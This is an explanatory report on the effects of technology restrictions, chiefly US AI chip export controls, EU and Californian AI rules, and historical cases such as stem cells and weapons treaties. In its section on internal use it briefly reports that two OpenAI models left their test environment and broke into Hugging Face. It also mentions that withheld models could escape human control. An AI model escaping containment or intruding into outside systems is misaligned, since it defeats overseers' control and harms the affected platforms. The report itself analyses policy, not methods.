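The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further because it covers chips that a Chinese company uses but does not own. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas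 data centres*).

Data centres that were already renting more than this to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue renting without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have trouble buying more chips. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

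On 12 November Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Nanos, Patel and Sherman add in *No Red Flags* (2026) that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

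These early figures may exaggerate the lasting effect, since some of the business could resume once companies have licences. Chinese companies could also move the business again. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Huawei's output and quality

One of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's Ascend series, the country's leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI puts that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents,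 roughly 60% of the middle estimate for all of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

The comparison between the two sites matters for training the largest models, which is easier when the chips are close together. It doesn't show how the two countries compare overall, because a company can spread its chips over many buildings. Horinger's computing equipment also needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a standard Nvidia H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is a bigger constraint than the power they use.

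Much of the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. The US restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Nvidia's chips also do nearly three times as much computing per gigabyte of memory, an advantage Epoch AI expects to grow to nine times in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but no Ascend chip will use this method until 2030.

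The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that favours keeping the controls, similarly calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Both estimates depend on forecasts for Chinese factories that outsiders cannot inspect, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to be close to catching up.

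Huawei's chips are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. A few chips can answer a user's question, whereas training a large model may require thousands to exchange data for weeks, and a software fault can interrupt the whole job. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

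DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern. According to TechNode (2026), the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and has no current plans to train on them. Huawei rates the chip at about half the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, so the installation would provide roughly as much computing power as Horinger does now. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

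Chinese companies can, however, train models on domestic chips. Huawei completed the main stage of training for openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, on its older Ascend 910B chips without any from Nvidia (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026)). OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei used the newer 910C for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It is unknown how much of DeepSeek V4's original training used Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the US cut off every foreign chip, Chinese companies could still train large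 models, but they would have far fewer chips.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they created a rival industry by forcing Chinese companies to buy domestically. The best evidence for this is a December 2026 Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives because of new US restrictions (AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026)). The report relies on four people familiar with the plans and includes no estimate of how much of this money would have gone to Chinese suppliers anyway. Beijing had also been pressing companies to buy domestic chips.

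But the Chinese government was trying to build this industry long before October 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with 204 billion and a third in 2024 with 344 billion. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the same percentage increase would have given the third about 300 billion yuan, so it was about 15% above the earlier trend. Two funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second came after the US had restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. Even so, most of the money in the third fund seems to continue an existing policy.

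Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to faster Chinese chip production but notes that this production began years before the AI boom. As with foreign encryption products in the 1990s, growth after the controls took effect does not show that the controls caused it.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. That would leave more business for Chinese suppliers, but the study covers only the effects on American companies, so it cannot show whether Chinese chipmakers grew faster as a result. A difference-in-differences study comparing Chinese makers of controlled and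 uncontrolled types of chip could show this.

Limits on Nvidia's sales give Chinese chipmakers more customers, but limits on memory and chipmaking machines make it harder for them to supply those customers. Huawei already cannot meet demand, so extra orders probably do little for its output in the short run. They could matter more over time, because steady sales pay for new factories and customers help find faults in the software. The controls probably increased China's determination to make its own chips and reduced the number of advanced chips it could make in the first few years. It is still uncertain whether they will eventually leave China with a stronger industry than it would otherwise have had.

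### Training with less computing power

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how much computing power a developer can save. DeepSeek trained it in 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, the weakened Nvidia chips that the first US rule allowed. Earlier that year, Meta had reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 outperformed the Llama model on most benchmarks. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

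Most of the saving came from using less of the model at a time. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters to process each token, a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of them belong to small sub-networks called experts, and the model selects only a few experts for each token. It therefore uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

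V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Training Llama took about 11.5 times as many operations as training DeepSeek's model, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. The chips in both runs did about the same amount of useful arithmetic per hour, even though H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slower exchange partly by having the chips calculate and transfer data at the same time. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

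Hugging Face suggests that scarcity encouraged this kind of efficiency. The work on slow data exchange is a clear example, because DeepSeek would have had less reason to do it if its chips had not been restricted. The larger saving is harder to credit to the controls, because Google researchers had published work on language models with many experts in 2017, and every developer wants to spend less on training.

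DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them too. If an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and a new method doubles what both can do with each chip, the American company still has ten times as much effective computing power. A Chinese developer closes the gap only with methods its rivals do not know about or cannot use. The techniques for coping with slow chips help it more than its rivals, but they only remove a disadvantage the rivals never had.

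Efficiency is a bigger problem for a rule with a fixed threshold. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with 760 H100s without crossing the threshold. V3's training run would take about five months on that many chips. As methods improve, developers will be able to train better models below the same limit, so a government that wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability would have to keep lowering it. A government may not mind these efficiency gains if its goal is to stay ahead of a rival, because its own companies benefit from the same methods.

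Efficient design also makes models cheaper to run. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, according to Fortune (2026). Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because companies can charge more for a better model or accept a loss to attract customers. DeepSeek expected to cut its price further once Huawei was making more Ascend 950 chips.

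### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not publish the parameters. This is a fair approximation of the gap between China and the US, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December.

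On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an earlier Artificial Analysis index and measures how much sooner a closed model had reached the same score as each leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model as of mid-2026, was 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose score it matched.

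*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those whose questions are private.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to ability on unfamiliar work, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But there are few private benchmarks, and the result depends on which skills they test.

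The measures differ even on how the lag has changed. It was widest on the Artificial Analysis index, at almost ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, but smallest on the 17 benchmarks around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. This may be partly because R1, unlike V3, worked through problems step by step before answering, a method OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. A single release can therefore change the apparent lag by several months.

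All these figures leave out models that are not available to test. Some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, which could make China look further behind than it is. Leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, which has the opposite effect.

### Why the lag does not measure the effect of the controls

The controls' effect on Chinese developers' lag is the difference between today's lag and the lag that would exist without the controls, which nobody has observed. If today's lag is six months, the controls have set Chinese developers back six months if they would otherwise have been level, but only one month if they would have been five months behind anyway.

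Developers can lag for reasons other than chips. Meta could buy any Nvidia chip it wanted, yet its 2023 model Llama 2 only "approached the frontier", according to SemiAnalysis, which calls it the first open model to do so. European developers also have access to the best chips, but the leading open-weight models now come from China. Talent, money and data evidently matter too. Developers that are behind do have one advantage, because they can study published research and learn from the outputs of stronger models without repeating every failed experiment.

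The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the leaders slowed to one point a month, the same eight-point gap would become an eight-month lag.

Chinese developers trained many of their models on chips they had bought before the rules tightened, or on rented and smuggled ones. A short lag behind American models in 2026 could mean that computing power matters less than the US government thought, or that Chinese companies got enough of it despite the controls. If the November 2026 rule sharply reduces rental, it may help to distinguish these explanations. A lag that grows over the following year or two would suggest that rented chips had been important, provided that China's domestic chip supply and the pace of American progress did not change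 much.

A chip shortage may also hurt companies mostly in ways that a comparison of the best models misses. A company can use nearly all its chips on one impressive model and have too few left to serve customers or try new ideas. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong 2026) introduces an interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief about why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than they can spend on computing power. This fits the shortage that DeepSeek's founder described in 2024, but it can't be converted into months of delay.

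## How developers and users have responded to AI rules so far

Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023, which let economists observe how people react when a government suddenly cuts off an AI service. The country's data protection authority objected that OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. Access resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns.

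*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed about 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It used difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for Italians who listed no organisation.

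The halving made headlines, but the same economists have since replaced the paper. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and found no significant change in overall output over the first four working days. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two days, possibly because ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in early 2023 and beginners were slow to notice the faults.

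Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4%, with the largest drop among beginners. Four months suits software projects better than four days, but it also gives unrelated differences between the countries more time to affect the result. The two studies disagree even about whether the block helped or hurt beginners, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

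There is clearer evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on a 100-point index on the first working day, and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures do not show how many people got back into ChatGPT. If Bonabi and colleagues are right about the lost output, many programmers did not, even though they are better equipped than most people to get around a block.

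People have also got around longer-lasting blocks. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China restricts it too. For *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy trained software to recognise wording typical of early versions of ChatGPT, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of about 340,000 scientific preprints. They estimate that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere. The gap appeared before China's first major chatbot opened to the general public.

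Scientists in blocked countries may have used ChatGPT more because they needed more help with their English. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the blocked ones. But more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries were Chinese, so the finding is mostly about China. Polishing an abstract also takes only one request, so a colleague with a foreign account can do it for a whole laboratory. A company that wanted to build a product on ChatGPT would find the block much harder to avoid.

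### Products withheld from the European Union

Companies have repeatedly launched AI products in the US while holding them back from the EU. Law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delay that year to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the General Data Protection Regulation. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. The table includes these companies' best-known cases and two others.

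| Product | Withheld from the EU | Law at issue | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | Data protection | July 2023 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | July 2024 | Data protection | Licence still excluded the EU in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | AI Act | October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Digital Markets Act | March 2025 |
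| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Still absent in October 2026 |

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the fullest count of delayed and withheld releases, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, 68 cases in total. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies.

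GovAI had to rely on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for their own delays. The dispute over Siri AI shows how hard it is to check such claims. Apple said that EU regulators had rejected all its plans for admitting rival assistants safely. A Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Bloomberg's Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to pressure Brussels, and thought in October that five more months was the best case (van Genabith, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, 2026).

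Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and Vision headsets, according to its statement *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not those of the Mac or the headset. The law therefore probably affected Apple's decision, whether or not Apple could have complied in time.

None of these cases is known to have moved any research. In 2024, Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model, off its European web app for 71 days. It had already trained the model, and European software developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Europeans lost some access, but the delay did not reduce or relocate frontier AI development. Finding out whether EU rules drive research away would require data on laboratories, staff and training runs,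 not just product launches.

Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies had delayed in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that companies now have better compliance teams and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. US export controls have since led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted version of its more powerful Mythos model, so Europe has lost access to both.

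### The AI Act so far

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. The 2024 delay of OpenAI's voice mode is a doubtful exception, because none of the Act's rules applied that year. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

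The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The EU has postponed other parts of the law. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reports that rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

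Developers have complied unevenly. The EU AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing, about a third of the total (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Some of the published summaries were hard to find. Incomplete paperwork costs developers much less than leaving the European market, and has so far been more common.

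### Warnings that companies would leave California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most powerful models and made developers liable for some of the harm they caused. Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would encourage technology companies to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can test the prediction directly.

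A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a detailed plan for preventing catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) summarises these as incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic endorsed the bill. After eleven months, no leading developer is publicly known to have left California because of the law.

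This is some evidence against the claim that any state regulation drives AI companies away, but it is weak evidence about whether SB 1047 would have done so, because the newer law demands much less. San Francisco Public Press notes that companies can remove trade secrets from their published safety plans, and that the state has no authority to review what they removed. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full versions.

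Moving would probably not have helped companies much under either law, because a company that moved to Texas but still offered its models in California could be covered. Lobbying for weaker rules was also cheaper than moving, and companies had help from the federal government, which has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, can't yet provide a second test because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents instead of 15 days.

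### Rules triggered by training compute

The EU and California both use the amount of computation used in training to identify the most powerful models before anyone knows what they can do. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

The earlier rule of six operations per active parameter per token also shows how much text DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could train on before reaching the EU threshold:

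V3: 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 trillion tokens

Llama 3.1 405B: 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which put it at a third of the EU threshold. Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion, nearly four times the amount it needed to reach the threshold. V3 did better in DeepSeek's tests, so the EU threshold covers only the weaker model, and California's covers neither.

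Reaching 10²⁵ operations is also fairly cheap. At the speed of Meta's training run, it would take about 8 million hours of H100 time, or $16 million at $2 an hour. To allow for mistakes in both directions, the EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets the developer of a model above it argue that the model does not.

Developers can improve a model without much more training compute by letting it reason for longer before each answer, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it got better returns from the later stages of training. This is a shift toward methods that a compute threshold captures poorly, but OpenAI had commercial reasons for it, and GPT-5 was probably still above the EU threshold. DeepSeek likewise had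 another reason to save compute, a chip shortage, and it released V3 more than seven months before the EU's duties began.

There is no good evidence that any developer has changed its methods to stay under a compute threshold. If many had, their models would cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders would struggle to see this, because leading companies now rarely publish how much compute they use.

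### Use inside the company before release

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or do research. A rule that applies only at release may therefore encourage the developer to keep a dangerous model in-house, where it can still escape human control or be stolen.

The EU's main duties on developers begin when they put a model on the market. Officials may hear about a model before then, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. California addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Brookings describes these summaries and the mandatory incident reports as a "continuous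 feedback loop". The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge how well this process works.

A July 2026 case showed how much regulators still depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

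In the US, federal testing before release is voluntary. By May 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the newsletter AI Central. Nobody has shown that a law has caused a company to keep a model internal instead of releasing it, but at least one company has done so on its own initiative.

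### Limits that developers set themselves

In April 2026, though no law required it, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If other developers stayed on trend, they would match it by about November, giving defenders a head start of several months at most.

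The head start was probably shorter in practice. By the end of May, OpenAI had its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, which GovAI lists alongside Mythos. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary users did not get everything the Glasswing organisations had.

Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed public access to this level of ability by about two months, and limited access to its most dangerous uses for longer. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders first could become a norm. OpenAI's restricted release is consistent with this, though OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

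Open-weight developers can't restrict access in this way because they have no control over a model once they publish it, so they can only change what it learns. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement.

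One test score does not show that Kimi can match Mythos Preview. But Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, so anyone with enough hardware can now train Kimi further on the material Moonshot left out.

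## Why some restrictions reduced activity and others moved or hid it

The table compares the rules that researchers and investigators have examined most closely. It leaves out the newer AI laws because nobody has measured whether they changed where or how companies develop models. "Unknown" means no usable estimate exists, so the true amount could be zero or large.

| Case | Type of rule and what it covered | Observed fall | Relocation | Concealment | Substitution | Quality of evidence |
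|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell policy, 2001–09 | Funding restriction on newer embryonic lines | Early dip, then recovery | To donors and states; amount abroad unknown | None known | Unknown | Fair, but studies disagree on size |
| Embryo editing | Mostly conduct bans on edited pregnancies | Unknown | Plans only | One confirmed experiment | Embryo screening; amount unknown | Poor |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Funding restriction on strengthening three groups of viruses | 21 projects halted, 10 later exempted | None shown | Unknown | Unknown | Good on halted projects, poor on the rest |
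| Biological weapons treaty, from 1975 | Conduct ban without inspection | None visible in the Soviet Union | Anthrax production, after an accident | Very large, but older than the treaty | Unknown | Good on the violation, poor on motives |
| Chemical weapons treaty, from 1997 | Conduct ban with inspection | About 72,000 tonnes destroyed, partly for other reasons | None known | Libya and Syria; total unknown | Unknown | Good on declared stocks only |
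| US encryption controls, to 2000 | Export control on strong encryption | Delay of about four years in ordinary browsers abroad | Some sales and development; amount unknown | Unknown | Weaker export versions | Fair on products, poor on use |
| US chip controls, to the end of 2025 | Export control on advanced AI chips | Legal purchases down by about three quarters | Rented chips; rough estimates only | Smuggling, about 29% of the fall | Weakened, domestic and more efficiently used chips | Fair on smuggling, poor on demand |

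### Six possible explanations

A government can restrict an activity that needs a scarce input by controlling that input. The chip controls fit this pattern best, because so few companies can make the chips. Embryo editing fits it worst, because a fertility clinic already has most of the equipment and the editing tools are cheap. Even so, only one team is known to have used them to start pregnancies.

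A second explanation is that work moves when another funder or country is ready to take it on. Stem cell research fits this explanation well, because donors, state governments and foreign partners helped American scientists continue. Encryption fits it worst, because strong foreign products were available but most people abroad did not switch to them.

When activity falls in one place and rises in another, the totals alone don't show that the same people moved. In January 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, made it harder for newcomers to get the endorsement they need to submit. The number of new submitters in quantitative biology dropped sharply, while submissions to bioRxiv, a similar site for biologists, stayed stable and then rose. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) concludes that the newcomers went to bioRxiv. That is plausible, but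 the totals show only that biologists as a whole kept posting papers. Tracking individual authors would show whether the excluded newcomers were among them.

Strong motivation explains why the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had a government's money and secrecy to support it, continued despite the ban. It explains the effect of the chip controls less well, because Chinese companies badly wanted the chips and still went without many of them.

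People may also comply because they accept the reason for a rule. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding rule most when they disagree with the reason for it, the field is "hot" and other money may be available. Embryo editing is the best example. After He Jiankui's experiment, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two pioneers of CRISPR, joined a call in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the signatories still supported editing embryos in the laboratory and treating patients' body cells. Encryption fits this explanation worst. American software companies rejected the government's reasons but obeyed anyway, because they could hardly hide a product sold to millions.

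Opponents of a rule can also try to change it, as some companies have. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that the embryo-editing company Origin Genomics wants to prove that the potential benefits of its technology outweigh the risks.

Visible activities should be harder to continue in secret. Chemical weapons fit this expectation well because armies need them by the tonne. The chip controls fit it worst, since smugglers moved servers in large numbers even though servers are bulky and leave customs records.

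The last explanation is that vague rules are easier to escape than precise ones. The review that replaced the gain-of-function pause fits this explanation, because it may have missed much of the relevant work. The first chip rule fits it worst, because it set exact limits and Nvidia designed new chips to stay within them. Precision seems to affect the form of displacement more than the amount. People can argue that their work is exempt from a vague rule, or use the limits in an exact rule to work out what they can make instead.

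The first two explanations work better when combined into one question, whether anyone else can supply what the rule takes away. Donors could replace federal grants for stem cells, and the Soviet state could supply its own weapons laboratories. Nobody could replace Nvidia's chips in the same numbers, and no funder is known to have taken over the halted virus projects. Embryo editing still fits poorly, because it lacks a reliable method and much medical demand, and the rules took away neither. With seven cases and six explanations, some combination was bound to fit fairly well, so this one needs testing on other cases.

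### The argument that law is a poor tool

The legal scholars Marchant and Pope argued in 2009 that governments should prohibit research by law only in extreme cases, and then as narrowly as possible. They wrote that scientists can move to another country and that legislators cannot foresee where research will lead. Laws are also slow to change and open to political pressure. They preferred codes of conduct, professional norms and limits on publication, because a scientist who breaks a professional norm loses standing with colleagues everywhere, whereas a national law applies only within its borders.

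Their best evidence is about how bans are drafted. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, legislators in at least 26 US states introduced bills against human cloning that defined it in at least 14 ways. The wording of bills in five states seemed to outlaw having identical twins but did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly. The United Nations failed to agree on a ban. Every country on record opposed cloning to produce a child, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well.

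However, this muddle did not lead to cloned people. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls a 2001 *WIRED* cover predicting that someone would clone a human within 12 months. He argues that a rogue laboratory was unrealistic because a whole team would have had to deceive their university's review board and risk their careers on a technique that had taken 277 attempts in sheep. A badly written law may be enough to prevent work that is also difficult, expensive and disreputable.

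That reply partly supports Marchant and Pope, since much of the restraint came from review boards and scientists' concern for their reputations. But norms also fail, as they did with He Jiankui. The only Chinese rule against his experiment was a guideline, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than a law. Marchant and Pope's evidence that scientists move is also weak. They pointed to prominent stem cell researchers who had changed countries, but the later study of gene-editing researchers found very few such moves.

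### The argument that societies often decline technologies

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people think. One of her examples is a US ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also says that countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies. If so, restraint can spread without a treaty, which would make leakage low or even negative.

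*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, the work typically does not just move abroad. Its main example is nuclear power. American safety rules made new plants uneconomical, and although the rules applied only in the US, the countries still building plants use designs from before 1970. This is suggestive, but those countries also had their own protests and reacted to the same accidents, so American rules may not be the main reason they still use old designs.

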